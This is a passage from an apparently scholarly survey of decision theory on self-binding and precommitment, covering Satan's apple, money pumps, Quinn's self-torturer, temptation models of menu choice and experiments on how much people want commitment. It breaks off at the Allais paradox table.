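Suppose she is confident that accepting the first piece would cause her to accept all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all. Her choice is then between −9 and 0, so she should refuse. The comparison in the table holds her later choices fixed, so it does not apply to her.

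Now suppose she is always certain that her present choice has no influence on her later ones. She can then treat those choices as settled, and Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million pieces would not stop her, because the next piece would still be worth having and nothing would hold her to the plan.

This reasoning belongs to causal decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, Eve would have a reason to refuse one piece if she thought that refusing it was a sign that she would refuse the others, even if it had no effect on her other choices. Meacham rules this out by assuming that she also regards her choices as evidentially independent, so both theories lead her to take every piece.

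Complete independence is a strong assumption, because for most people refusing something once makes it a little easier or harder to refuse again. Arntzenius and colleagues treat binding as the extreme form of this influence.

A weaker form of binding is sometimes enough. In another of their examples, Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and wins a large prize if he says "1" on infinitely many of them. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time and might say "0" for ever. They think that if he can make himself more likely to keep saying "1" by forming an intention at the start to do so, he would be irrational not to form it. Fred never has a reason to abandon his intention, whereas Eve has a reason to abandon hers at every piece she planned to refuse.

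### Advisers in cubicles and locks that slip

Arntzenius and colleagues try to make it easier to believe that rationality could require Eve to get herself expelled. They replace her with infinitely many advisers, each in a separate cubicle and in charge of one piece. The advisers decide simultaneously and care only about Eve. Adviser 37 knows that nothing he does will affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every other adviser should likewise recommend taking his own piece, and together they get Eve expelled.

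These advisers all want the same result, unlike the voters who sold their votes for $5 each, who had interests of their own. The advisers still cannot reach it, because any adviser who refuses a piece could do better for Eve by accepting it. The only combination that no adviser would want to change alone is the one in which they all accept.

The comparison is persuasive only if Eve's successive choices are as separate as the advisers' are. A critic can say that a person, unlike a crowd, can make a decision now and act on it later. Arntzenius and colleagues would reply that if Eve can do this reliably, she can bind herself, and that if she can't, she is unlucky but not irrational. They conclude that binding, long known to help people like Ulysses whose values will change, can also be indispensable to a perfectly rational person whose values never change. Meacham rejects the principle he finds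 behind this defence, that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

The binding has to be extremely reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that if Eve resolved to refuse every piece but had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each, she would accept infinitely many pieces with probability 1. On average she would slip once in every ten million offers, and there are infinitely many offers.

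The trouble arises because the failures are independent and the chance of failure never shrinks. A lock might instead have a 1% chance of failing completely and otherwise hold for ever. If it stops Eve after ten pieces, her expected value is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × (−9), or about 0.9. That is far better than −9, even though this lock is much more likely to fail at the outset than Dreier's Eve is to slip on any one offer.

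### Money pumps

Eve's case also bears on a common way of arguing that certain preferences are irrational. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with a sure loss. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives an example with three pies. Someone prefers apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple, and owns one pie of each kind. They will receive three offers, whatever they do about the earlier ones:

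1. A blueberry pie for a cherry pie and 10 cents.
2. An apple pie for a blueberry pie and 10 cents.
3. A cherry pie for an apple pie and 10 cents.

If each preference is worth more than 10 cents, this person accepts all three offers and ends up with the same pies and 30 cents less.

In an older version of the pump, each offer depends on acceptance of the one before, so a person who foresees the later offers can refuse the first trade and lose nothing. Foresight doesn't help in Hedden's version, which he takes from Tom Dougherty. Refusing the first trade does not prevent the other two, and the owner would rather have the blueberry pie whether or not those trades go ahead. But the owner would pay up to 30 cents beforehand to be unable to trade at all. As in Eve's case, a ban on just one trade would be worthless.

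Many philosophers conclude that cyclic preferences like these, which lead round in a circle, are irrational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that Eve is also open to a money pump, although her preferences have no obvious defect. She likes apple and wants to stay in the Garden.

In *Persons, Populations, and Value*, Kowalczyk (2020) describes an infinite pump that can be adapted to Eve's case. Suppose Eve has ordered the whole apple, which would leave her at −9. For a fee of 1, Satan lets her change the order to the first piece only. He then lets her add the second piece for half of what it is worth to her, then the third on the same terms, and so on, faster and faster. Every change is worth more to her than its fee. After infinitely many changes, her order is again for the whole apple, and she has paid 1.25 in fees.

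Bartha and colleagues call the underlying pattern discontinuity at infinity. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, states it as follows. Each plan in a series is better than the one before, and the series approaches a limiting plan, but the utility of that limiting plan is lower than the limit of the utilities:

*A*₁ < *A*₂ < *A*₃ < ... → *A*, but the limit of *u*(*A*ₙ) is greater than *u*(*A*)

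For Eve, *A*ₙ is the plan to take the first *n* pieces. As *n* grows, the values of these plans approach 1, but the plans themselves approach the plan to take every piece, which is worth −9.

Rubio notes that if Eve could take her time, she could go on eating forever and never have eaten infinitely many pieces. But taking one's time doesn't help in another case that Bartha and colleagues discuss. Saint Peter lets a dead person choose how many days to spend in heaven by making tick marks in an endless notebook, one for each day, but the person has to make the marks in hell. One more mark always seems worth the moment it takes, and someone who never stops marking never leaves hell. Such a person would do well to ask for a notebook with a finite number of pages, so that the marking has to end.

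Bartha and colleagues consider whether binding or further deliberation could solve these problems. Eve might deliberate by estimating how likely she is to take every piece, adjusting her inclination to take each one accordingly, and repeating the process. In a simplified version of the case, they show that her inclinations stop changing only when she is certain, for each piece, whether she would take it if she reached it. But they can also stop changing when she is certain she would take every piece, so deliberation does not guarantee that she stays in the Garden. They conclude that if neither solution works, money-pump arguments are invalid, because an agent can be open to a money pump without having irrational preferences.

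In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money-pump arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, and rejects the objection that infinite series of trades discredit them. In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales defends causal decision theory against arguments from predictable losses.

One reason to treat infinite cases separately is that whichever pieces Eve takes, she could have done better. Doing worse than some available alternative is therefore no sign of irrationality in her case, though it may be in the pie owner's. This excuses Eve for taking ten pieces when she could have taken eleven, which leaves her less than a thousandth of a unit worse off, but not for taking every piece, which leaves her 9 units worse off than refusing every offer.

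### If the offers come to an end

No real person faces infinitely many offers, so it matters how much of this still holds when the number is finite. With finitely many pieces, there is always one that would get Eve expelled, and she can refuse it. Suppose Satan cuts the apple into 20 pieces and expels her if she takes more than ten. Once she holds ten, she refuses the next. By backward induction, she takes the first ten pieces, which are the largest, and stops without any help.

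Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, distinguish two arguments in the work of Arntzenius and colleagues. The first is that an agent is not to blame for choosing a dominated plan when every available plan is dominated by another, which can happen only if there are infinitely many plans. The second, which resembles Gallow's defence of a predictable loss, is that a person's earlier and later choices are like the moves of different players. If that is a good argument, it also applies to finite cases. Hedden, who holds that only single decisions can be rational or irrational, would say the same about the pies.

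Russell and Isaacs also describe a case with only two choices but unlimited possible winnings. Lin owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the ticket's average value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so that average is infinite. Lin cares only about money and values every dollar equally, so the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum.

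A stranger has a ticket for a separate gamble with the same rules, and he will visit Lin unless she pays $50 to keep him away. If he comes, he will first tell her what her own ticket has won, then offer her his ticket in exchange for hers plus $100. Whatever hers has won, it is a finite amount, so his undecided ticket will look better and she will trade. Today the two tickets are equally good and the exchange would amount to giving away $100, so she pays the $50.

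This passes the three-part test but fails the stricter reading, because Lin reverses her view of the exchange when she learns what she has won. She has less of an excuse than Eve, because she could have met the stranger and kept her own ticket, which would have saved her $50, and no other plan dominates that one. Russell and Isaacs take such behaviour as evidence against preferences like hers.

### The self-torturer

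A finite series of offers can also cause trouble if no single step seems to make the difference. In a 1990 case by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000, and each one-step increase is too small for him to feel. Once a week he may either leave the dial where it is or turn it up one step and receive $10,000. He may never turn it down. Before each decision he can try out settings and compare them, after which the dial goes back to where it was.

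Neighbouring settings feel the same, so he has a clear reason to take the money every week. But settings far apart feel very different. If he continues to 1,000, he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences form a cycle, like the pie owner's, and they do not change over time. He could write down all these comparisons before the first week and still agree with them years later. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, thinks such preferences are common. A smoker would always rather quit after the next cigarette than before it, but would rather quit now than never.

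The man passes the three-part test as long as a fixed set of comparisons between pairs of outcomes counts as a ranking. A stricter critic could say that someone whose preferences run in a circle has no ranking to keep fixed. Either way, the proof that binding is worthless does not apply to him, because it assumes transitive preferences.

If he looks only one week ahead, he ends up at 1,000, and he would pay beforehand to prevent this. Foresight can keep him out of agony, but it doesn't remove his reason to bind himself. Suppose, for illustration, that he prefers the higher of two settings, with its extra money, if they are fewer than 100 steps apart, and the lower one otherwise. Backward induction then gives these results:

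| Current setting | Where advancing would lead | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| 901 to 999 | 1,000 | Advances |
| 900 | 1,000 | Stops |
| 801 to 899 | 900 | Advances |
| 800 | 900 | Stops |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 1 to 99 | 100 | Advances |
| 0 | 100 | Stops |

At 900 he knows that if he takes one more step, he will end up 100 steps higher, at 1,000, so he stops. This means that if he passes 800 he will end up at 900, so he would stop at 800 for the same reason, and the pattern repeats down to 0. He therefore never starts and earns nothing, even though he prefers setting 50, with $500,000, to setting 0. He cannot go to 50 and stop, because once there he would continue to 100. A lock that held the dial at 50 would solve this problem, so he has reason to pay for one.

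The lock would not help him decide where to stop, because he would rather set it at 51 than at 50, and at 52 than at 51. Like Eve choosing her pieces all at once, he has no best option, although he has only 1,001 settings to choose from.

### Where he should stop

Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. This is resolute choice, and if the man is capable of it, he doesn't need a lock. Quinn assumed he is, since the man has the willpower to stop. But when he reaches the planned setting, the next step offers $10,000 for a change he can't feel, just as the previous one did. If that was a good enough reason to continue last week, he has to explain why it isn't now. Russell and Isaacs, discussing Lin, object that resolute choice lets decision theory guide one special decision and none of the others.

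The plan has some merit in this case, however. The man's comparisons between neighbouring settings would lead him to 1,000, which he wants to avoid, so he can hardly rely on them alone. A plan lets him use comparisons between distant settings as well.

Others may deny that he has reason to prefer every step. Suppose he would give up more than $10 million to get from 1,000 back to 0, and suppose one can measure how bad each setting is in money. Then the 1,000 steps together do him more than $10 million worth of harm, an average of more than $10,000 each, so at least one step must harm him by more than the $10,000 he is paid for it. He may not notice this by comparing neighbouring settings, but he could compare each of them with 0. If he cannot tell 400 from 0 but can tell 401 from 0, he has found a difference between 400 and 401 that he could not feel directly.

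On this view, he should correct his preferences and stop before the steps that would leave him worse off, so he doesn't need to bind himself. But the argument depends on each setting having a definite cost in money, and someone with cyclic preferences does not value the settings that way. The man can also insist that a difference he can't feel is no reason to give up $10,000. Quinn wanted to know how he should act on the preferences he actually has. As Portmore remarks, telling him to get more rational ones does not answer that question, and he may be unable to change them.

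One can also treat the man's aim as vague. He wants to become rich without living in serious pain, and no exact setting marks where serious pain begins, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap of sand. Quinn noted that no first setting can be identified that the man likes less than 0, so the sharp limit of 100 steps in the table is a simplification. If his aim is vague, the claim that one more step never matters is as suspect as the claim that one more grain never makes a heap. He should go on while the pain is clearly trivial and stop before it is clearly serious, but in between he may do either.

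This seems closest to how sensible people treat a last cigarette or a last drink. It still leaves him some reason to bind himself, because if he is permitted to continue at each point in the middle range, he could drift through all of it without making a clear mistake until the end.

Portmore accepts for the sake of argument that every step would satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, and asks why he might still be allowed to stop. The puzzle looks like a contradiction. At any setting, the man would prefer advancing once and then stopping to staying where he is, so it seems that he should advance. But if he should advance at every setting, and he always does what he should, he will reach 1,000. He prefers 0 to 1,000, so it seems that he should not take the first step.

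The first argument considers what the man could do after advancing, while the second considers what he would do. Portmore thinks both are mistaken, and that one should consider only what he could do while responding appropriately to his reasons. Suppose a person could come to believe that vitamins prolong life only by mistaking a correlation for a cause. Even if the belief were true and useful, it would be odd to say that the person ought to form it. Similarly, Portmore argues that in some cases the man could advance only by responding inappropriately to his reasons, so he is not required to advance. If Portmore is right, the man can stop without a lock and without being irrational.

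### When preferences leave the choice open

Preferences may also be incomplete, so that the agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2024) describes Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. Offered four matchsticks for two of her marbles, she can't say whether she prefers to trade or to keep what she has. If she were indifferent, adding a fifth matchstick would make her prefer the trade, but she still can't say which she prefers.

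Hedden shows how such preferences can lead to a loss in a case he calls Scuba or Safari. One box contains a ticket for a scuba trip to Australia, and another a ticket for a safari in Botswana. A traveller has no preference between the trips, and adding $50 to either would not change this. She first chooses which box will also contain $50, and later takes one of the boxes.

Suppose she puts the money in the scuba box. Since she does not prefer scuba with $50 to a plain safari, her preferences allow her to take the safari box. She then ends up with a plain safari when she could have had a safari and $50, which she prefers throughout.

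This case meets the three-part test only weakly. Eve and the pie owner prefer to accept each offer when it comes, whereas the traveller has no preference for or against the plain safari. Kowalczyk would call this a non-forcing money pump, because the traveller's preferences permit the losing sequence without requiring it.

Her reason to pay for binding is weaker too. If she made both choices arbitrarily, as if by tossing a coin each time, she would miss the $50 half the time. A commitment to take whichever box she puts the money in would always get her the $50, so before the first choice it would be worth up to $25. But once the money is in the scuba box, the commitment would guarantee her scuba with $50. She does not prefer that to the plain safari she might otherwise take, so she no longer has a clear reason to pay.

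She could also manage without binding herself by deciding on a trip at the start, putting the money in that box and sticking to her decision. Like Fred, and unlike Eve, she would never have a reason to change it.

It is disputed whether she would be irrational not to do this. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* discusses a similar pair of choices, in which someone picks either coffee or tea and may then exchange it for a slightly worse version of the drink they turned down. Suppose they choose tea over an excellent coffee and can then exchange the tea for a good coffee. If avoiding a loss matters, they should keep the tea. Now suppose they instead choose the good coffee over an excellent tea and can then exchange the coffee for the tea from the first case. For the same reason, they should keep the coffee.

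In both cases the final choice is between the same tea and the same good coffee, so the drinks can't explain why tea is the right choice in one and coffee in the other. The cases differ only in which drink is no longer available, and the paper argues that giving weight to that drink would be the mistake of caring about sunk costs. It concludes that people with such preferences can run a money pump on themselves without being any less rational. Gustafsson disagrees, since he uses money-pump arguments to defend completeness, among other axioms.

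## A tempting item on a menu

The proof that binding is worthless assumes that the agent values a menu only for the option it would choose from it. Many dieters would also care about the options they turn down. A dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves burgers, even if she would order the salad at both.

### Ranking menus before choosing from them

Gul and Pesendorfer's *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) summarises their 2001 model of such people. The agent chooses a menu in the first period and an item from it in the second. It consumes nothing in the first period, so its choice of menu shows only which options it wants to have later.

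A standard consumer judges a menu by its best item. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, adding everything on B to A makes no difference to her. Gul and Pesendorfer drop this assumption and make four weaker ones about how the agent ranks menus:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- It is continuous, so a tiny change to the items on a menu never makes the menu's value jump.
- It satisfies independence. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery between A and some third menu to a lottery between B and that third menu at the same odds. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, explain that this includes not caring whether chance plays its part before or after the choice from the menu.
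- It satisfies Set Betweenness. If A is at least as good as B, then the menu that combines all their items is no better than A and no worse than B.

In symbols, with ≽ for "at least as good as" and ∪ for combining two menus, Set Betweenness is

A ≽ B implies A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

The idea behind it is that only the most tempting item on a menu does harm. If that item is on A, adding B does no further harm. If it is on B, adding A does no harm to a diner who already faces B.

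Suppose a diner would rather have only salad available than only a burger. Set Betweenness then allows three rankings:

| Ranking of the menus | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Salad only = both > burger only | The burger does not tempt her |
| Salad only > both = burger only | She expects to give in |
| Salad only > both > burger only | She expects to resist, at a cost |

It rules out ranking the two-item menu first, as someone unsure of her future tastes might. It also rules out ranking that menu last, as someone might if she would feel guilty about eating a burger only when she could have had salad.

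### Two dinners

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent who meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

W(A) = (highest *u* + *v* on A) − (highest *v* on A)

Here *u* is an item's value when it is the only one available, and *v* measures how tempting it is. In the second period the agent chooses the item with the highest *u* + *v*. The menu is worth the *u* of the chosen item minus the gap between the highest *v* on the menu and the *v* of the chosen item. This gap, the cost of self-control, is zero if the agent chooses the most tempting item.

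Suppose the salad has a *u* of 5 and a *v* of 0, and the burger has a *u* of 2. A menu with only the salad is worth 5.

| Burger's *v* | Salad's *u* + *v* | Burger's *u* + *v* | She eats | Value of the two-item menu | Most she would pay to remove the burger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Burger | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Salad | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 |

When the burger's *v* is 4, she gives in and gets a meal worth 2. When it is 2, she eats the salad, but resisting the burger lowers her utility by 2, so she would pay to have the burger taken off the menu even though she won't eat it.

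The amount she would pay rises with the burger's *v* until it reaches 3. Beyond that point she gives in, so a more tempting burger doesn't increase the amount.

Only the first dinner meets the three-part test. She would accept the burger, she would pay beforehand to make that impossible, and on Gul and Pesendorfer's account her preferences don't change. The second dinner fails the first condition because she would turn the burger down.

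The proof fails for both dinners because it assumes that removing an option leaves the value of the remaining plans unchanged. The plan to eat salad is worth 5 when there is no burger. With a burger on the menu, the same plan is worth 1 at the first dinner and 3 at the second.

### Options that do harm without being taken

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a point much like the second example. He imagines a computer game in which a corridor that bypasses all the enemies is always visible. A player who never uses it may still enjoy the game less, because they could have skipped every fight. Yudkowsky thinks that having more options should never hurt an ideally rational agent, and that it hurts people because they are not ideally rational. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, however, makes no mistake when she pays to avoid temptation, because she finds it unpleasant to resist.

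An option that nobody takes can also do harm by changing what people choose. In *Willpower and compromise effect*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019) give an agent a fixed stock of willpower. The agent can choose an item only if the gap between that item's *v* and the highest *v* on the menu is no larger than this stock. Suppose a customer who wants to rent an economy car has a willpower of 3, and the economy, mid-size and luxury cars have *v* values of 0, 2 and 4. If the firm offers only the economy and mid-size cars, he takes the economy car. If it adds the luxury car, he no longer has enough willpower to choose the economy car, so he takes the mid-size one. He would pay to remove the luxury car, although he never takes it. The paper also shows that a firm may profit from including such an option when customers don't foresee its effect.

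People may also want a smaller menu to avoid regret, so a preference for fewer options does not prove temptation. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) cites earlier work in which even an inferior option can make a menu worse by increasing regret afterwards, and adds the prospect of hindsight scrutiny as another reason.

### Giving in and changing one's mind

Strotz's theory also predicts that the diner would pay to avoid the burger, but for a different reason. Like his shopper, she will want something else by dinner time. In this framework, she chooses the item with the highest *v* and uses *u* only to break ties. Beforehand, she values the menu at the *u* of what she will end up eating.

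The two theories agree about the first dinner. Strotz's diner also eats the burger, values the two-item menu at 2, and would give up as much as 3 to avoid it. Gul and Pesendorfer show that their model can reproduce the behaviour of Strotz's agent for any finite set of choices without chance events. With *v* multiplied by a large enough constant, resisting lowers utility so much that their agent always takes the most tempting item.

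The theories differ on the second dinner, where Strotz's diner would again eat the burger because its *v* is higher than the salad's. Someone who would pay to remove the burger, but eats the salad when the burger is still available, fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model but not Strotz's.

An observer needs to know both how a diner ranks menus and what she eats, or expects to eat. Suppose a diner with changing tastes is unsure whether she will be tempted, and expects to eat the burger two times out of three. She values the two-item menu at 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2 = 3, the same as the diner who resists, so an observer who saw only their rankings of menus couldn't tell them apart.

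Continuity also separates the theories, at least in principle. If the burger's *v* rises from 0 to 0.01, the value of the two-item menu falls from 5 to 4.99 for Gul and Pesendorfer's diner. Strotz's diner switches from the salad to the burger, so the menu's value falls from 5 to 2.

### Are these preferences really constant?

Gul and Pesendorfer write that their approach "does not postulate a change in preference." But it looks very much as if the diner changes her mind, since she prefers salad to a burger when she considers each alone and then picks the burger when she can have either.

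Their claim makes sense if an outcome includes the menu as well as the meal. At the first dinner, the possible outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Salad, with no burger available | 5 |
| Burger, with no salad available | 2 |
| Burger, with salad available | 2 |
| Salad, with a burger available | 5 − 4 = 1 |

The diner can agree with this ranking both in the morning and at dinner. In the morning, she thinks that if the burger is on the menu, she had better eat it, because the strain of resisting would outweigh the benefit of the better meal. On this description, her ranking of later acts also stays fixed, so her case fits even the stricter reading of "unchanged preferences".

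A critic may suspect that anyone can make a change of preference disappear by adding enough detail to the outcomes. The force of this objection depends on whether the agent could reasonably care about the added detail. Eating a salad while struggling not to order a burger is a worse experience than just eating a salad, so it seems fair to include the menu in the outcome. But at the first dinner she eats the burger, so she never has that experience, and her choices would be the same if she had simply come to like burgers more.

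So the dinner that meets the three-part test is also the one where her choices cannot show that her preferences stayed the same. The second dinner gives some indirect support to the idea that they did. If people give something up to avoid temptations they would resist, resisting is probably a real burden. Resisting some temptations would then be more of a burden than it is worth, and a person with constant preferences could sensibly give in to them.

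Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, is more willing to say that *v* stands for a second set of preferences. He describes choice as a compromise between a normative preference, the person's view of what is best for them, and a temptation preference, which reflects their desires. Both could stay the same for years, and a conflict between them would then not be a change of preference. But it raises the question of why only one of them affects the choice of menu.

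### Menus that tempt

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, *v* does not directly affect the choice of menu because the first period comes before any temptation. Noor objects that the idea of eating a burger tonight may tempt the diner this morning. She may then choose one restaurant because it serves burgers, although she believes the other would be better for her.

Noor (2005), in *Commitment and Self-Control*, models this by letting menus tempt too. When nothing else is at stake, the agent chooses the menu for which

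δ × W + γ × (highest *v* on the menu)

is greatest. The constant δ discounts the menu's later value, and γ, which is smaller than δ, measures how much tomorrow's temptations tempt the agent today. Let δ be 0.9 and γ be 0.8.

| Burger's *v* | Salad-only restaurant | Restaurant with both | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 | Both |
| 2 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.3 | Salad only |

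Only the diner who would resist the burger binds herself. So the first dinner, which passed the three-part test, now fails the second condition. The diner who would give in would have paid to bind herself only at an earlier time when the burger did not tempt her at all.

Noor argues that such a time may not exist, and that an observer may be unable to identify it if it does. He treats the first period as hypothetical, which is awkward for a theory whose basic evidence is the person's ranking of menus in that period. He proposes using choices between delayed rewards instead. If distant temptations are easier to resist, as the impatient saver's reversal suggests, the person's choices should approach their normative preference as the rewards become more distant.

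Noor's theory would help explain why people buy so little commitment. He mentions an estimate that a perfect way to commit one's finances would be worth 36% of consumption at age twenty, yet contracts that force workers to save are rare. Many alcoholics who say they want disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, don't keep taking it. When a 1986 US tax reform removed the tax benefits of individual retirement accounts for people with higher incomes, contributions fell by 62%, although the penalties for early withdrawal stayed the same. Most savers had apparently valued the tax break more than the commitment.

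### Paying to avoid a story

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people who would rather not face a temptation that they expected to resist. Each of 120 participants wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The participants then had to watch a number that changed every second, for up to an hour, and enter the last number they had seen whenever a prompt appeared. They earned $2 for each correct answer to the five prompts. Anyone who read the chosen story gave up the pay for one prompt.

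Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a choice between the two during the task. Ranking a menu higher made participants more likely to get it, but everyone had at least a 50% chance of getting the choice. Toussaert could therefore observe what people did when given a choice they had wanted to avoid.

| Ranking | What it suggests | Share of participants |
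|---|---|---|
| No story > choice > story | Resists at a cost | 35.8% |
| No story > choice = story | Gives in | 2.5% |
| Choice ranked first | Values flexibility | 34.2% |
| No story = choice > story | Not tempted | 9.2% |
| No story > story > choice | Expects guilt | 6.7% |

If people had ranked the menus at random, about 7.7% would have given any particular ranking. The 43 people in the first row also behaved as the model predicts. Of the 27 who got the choice, only one read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants.

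Toussaert let participants offer up to 50 cents, or up to ten minutes of extra work, to replace a menu with one they had ranked higher. Of the 43 who wanted to avoid having the choice, only 25 would give up anything to do so, and the average offer was worth 14 cents. When Toussaert counted only the preferences that people would give up money or time for, the share who resisted with difficulty fell to 23.3%.

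The offers rose with curiosity, averaging 20 cents among those interested in the story and 7 cents among the rest. They did not rise with people's estimates of how likely they were to read the story, though they should have if people were afraid of giving in. There was also some sign that resisting hurt performance, since 52% of those without access answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32% of those who had the choice. This difference was only marginally significant once Toussaert allowed for people's preferences. Psychologists also disagree about whether exercising self-control leaves people with less of it afterwards.

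These participants resemble the diner at the second dinner. Only three of the 120 gave the ranking that the three-part test requires, that of someone who expects to give in and would rather be bound. The experiment took place within two hours in a laboratory with no other distractions, so people may have found it unusually easy to predict their own behaviour and to resist temptation.

The results fit Set Betweenness less well. At least 49 participants gave rankings that it rules out, mostly by ranking the choice first. Some of them may have wanted to keep their options open. Others may already have been tempted when they ranked the menus, as Noor would suggest, since they had just watched the experimenter read the winning story and look surprised.

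*Information and Temptation* (2023) reports a similar pattern with a more uncomfortable temptation. Participants could find out whether claiming a bonus earlier had reduced a donation to charity. Almost half ranked the menus as if they were tempted by this information but did not want it. Only a small share of these people made inconsistent choices, and for the rest the burden of self-control was large enough to matter.

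In a larger experiment, more people gave in. Cobb-Clark, Silva-Goncalves and colleagues (2026, *The Conceptual Foundations of Self-Control and its Link to Impulsivity and Attention*) asked 443 Australian adults to do a similar task online, with funny videos to watch during breaks. Participants could ask to be limited to one break, and 200 of them ranked this option first and were willing to do extra work to get it. Of these, 138 expected to take their ideal number of breaks even without the limit, but only 71 took that number or fewer. The other 67 took more, though they had wanted the limit and had not expected to give in.

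The remaining 62 participants expected that they would depart from their ideal. They are the most likely to meet the first two conditions of the test, although we cannot tell from the experiment whether their preferences stayed the same.

Cobb-Clark and colleagues also asked people to divide work between two days, first a week ahead and then on the earlier day, to measure whether they changed their plans as the date approached. The tendency to change plans had almost no correlation with demand for commitment. This is evidence against the idea that people bind themselves mainly because they expect their preferences to shift, but there would also be no correlation if many people asked for commitment by mistake.

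### Commitment by mistake

Many people outside these experiments also accept commitment when it is free or cheap. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Marco Casari with people who had switched between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. About 62% of them committed to the later payment when doing so was free, but only 18% did when it cost $2. In a field study, 28.8% of customers took a savings account that restricted withdrawals and paid no extra interest.

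In *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues found 31 studies of such offers. On average, 35% of participants accepted penalties for missing a goal, and 46% accepted limits on their choices. A more recent count of 14 penalty studies, cited in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), found an average acceptance rate of 22%, with a range from 11% to 73%.

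Carrera and colleagues suspected that many people accept these contracts because they misjudge their value or want to please the experimenter. They offered 1,292 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next month. The second offer can never pay more than the first, so its only attraction is the commitment. They also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if members made fewer than a set number of visits.

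| Number of visits | Accepted a contract to reach it | Accepted a contract to stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 28–34% |
| 12 | 49% | 28–34% |
| 16 | 32% | 28–34% |

People who accepted a contract to go to the gym more were also more likely to accept one to go less. In the final version of *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. No ordinary theory of self-control explains why the same people would accept both, though a few people may worry that they exercise too much.

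Errors of this kind do not cancel out, because when a contract is worthless to nearly everyone, mistakes about its value can only increase the number of people who accept it. People with good self-control are especially likely to accept a worthless contract, because they expect to meet its terms anyway and have little to lose. This offers another explanation for a pattern Toussaert notes in several studies, that people who choose commitment tend to be those who would have resisted temptation without it.

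Carrera and colleagues also told some members how often they had gone to the gym in the past and how much earlier participants had overestimated their future visits. This information lowered acceptance of the contracts for more visits by 7 percentage points. It should have raised acceptance if people accept commitment because they recognise their own weakness.

Their results weaken the evidence from Toussaert's experiment less than they weaken the evidence from take-up rates. Toussaert observed participants' full rankings, what they would pay, what they expected to do and what they did, and random error is unlikely to make all of these agree. Half of the participants made offers that didn't fully match their rankings, but among the 60 whose offers did, 25 had the preferences of someone who resists temptation but finds it hard.

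A field experiment in Exley and Naecker's *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* (2016) suggests that people also bind themselves partly as a signal to others. Someone who does this may want a reputation for binding herself more than she wants to be bound.

People may also misjudge how much commitment they need. In an online experiment, Ek and Samahita (2023), in *Too much commitment?*, let participants pay to have tempting YouTube videos removed while they worked. Some paid too much because they were too pessimistic about how well they would work with the videos available. But buying too little commitment caused a greater total loss than buying too much.

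Breaking a commitment is not always a sign of a mistake, either. Detkova (2025), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, describes a joint experiment with Egor Stoyan in which people could commit themselves to transcribing lines of Greek letters a week later. They knew that chance would determine whether the work was easy or hard, and that the contract would apply either way. They accepted about half of the contracts, and more than a third of the accepted contracts were too weak to make them do the work if it was hard. They seem to have risked a penalty in return for an added incentive to do the work if it was easy.

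When people have to pay either to keep an option open or to close it, they may care more about keeping it open. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes an experiment on privacy choices in which some participants had to pay to delay their decision and others had to pay to commit to privacy in advance. It compared each group with one that could do either for free and found that participants valued flexibility more than commitment.

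## A gamble offered after some uncertainty has cleared

An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to bind itself against a gamble a stranger may offer after a coin toss, because the toss doesn't change which option it prefers. But many people don't weigh gambles by expected utility. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known example in 1953. With a small change, it becomes an offer that a person would accept but would pay beforehand to be prevented from accepting.

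### The Allais preferences

Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. A person chooses between options A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

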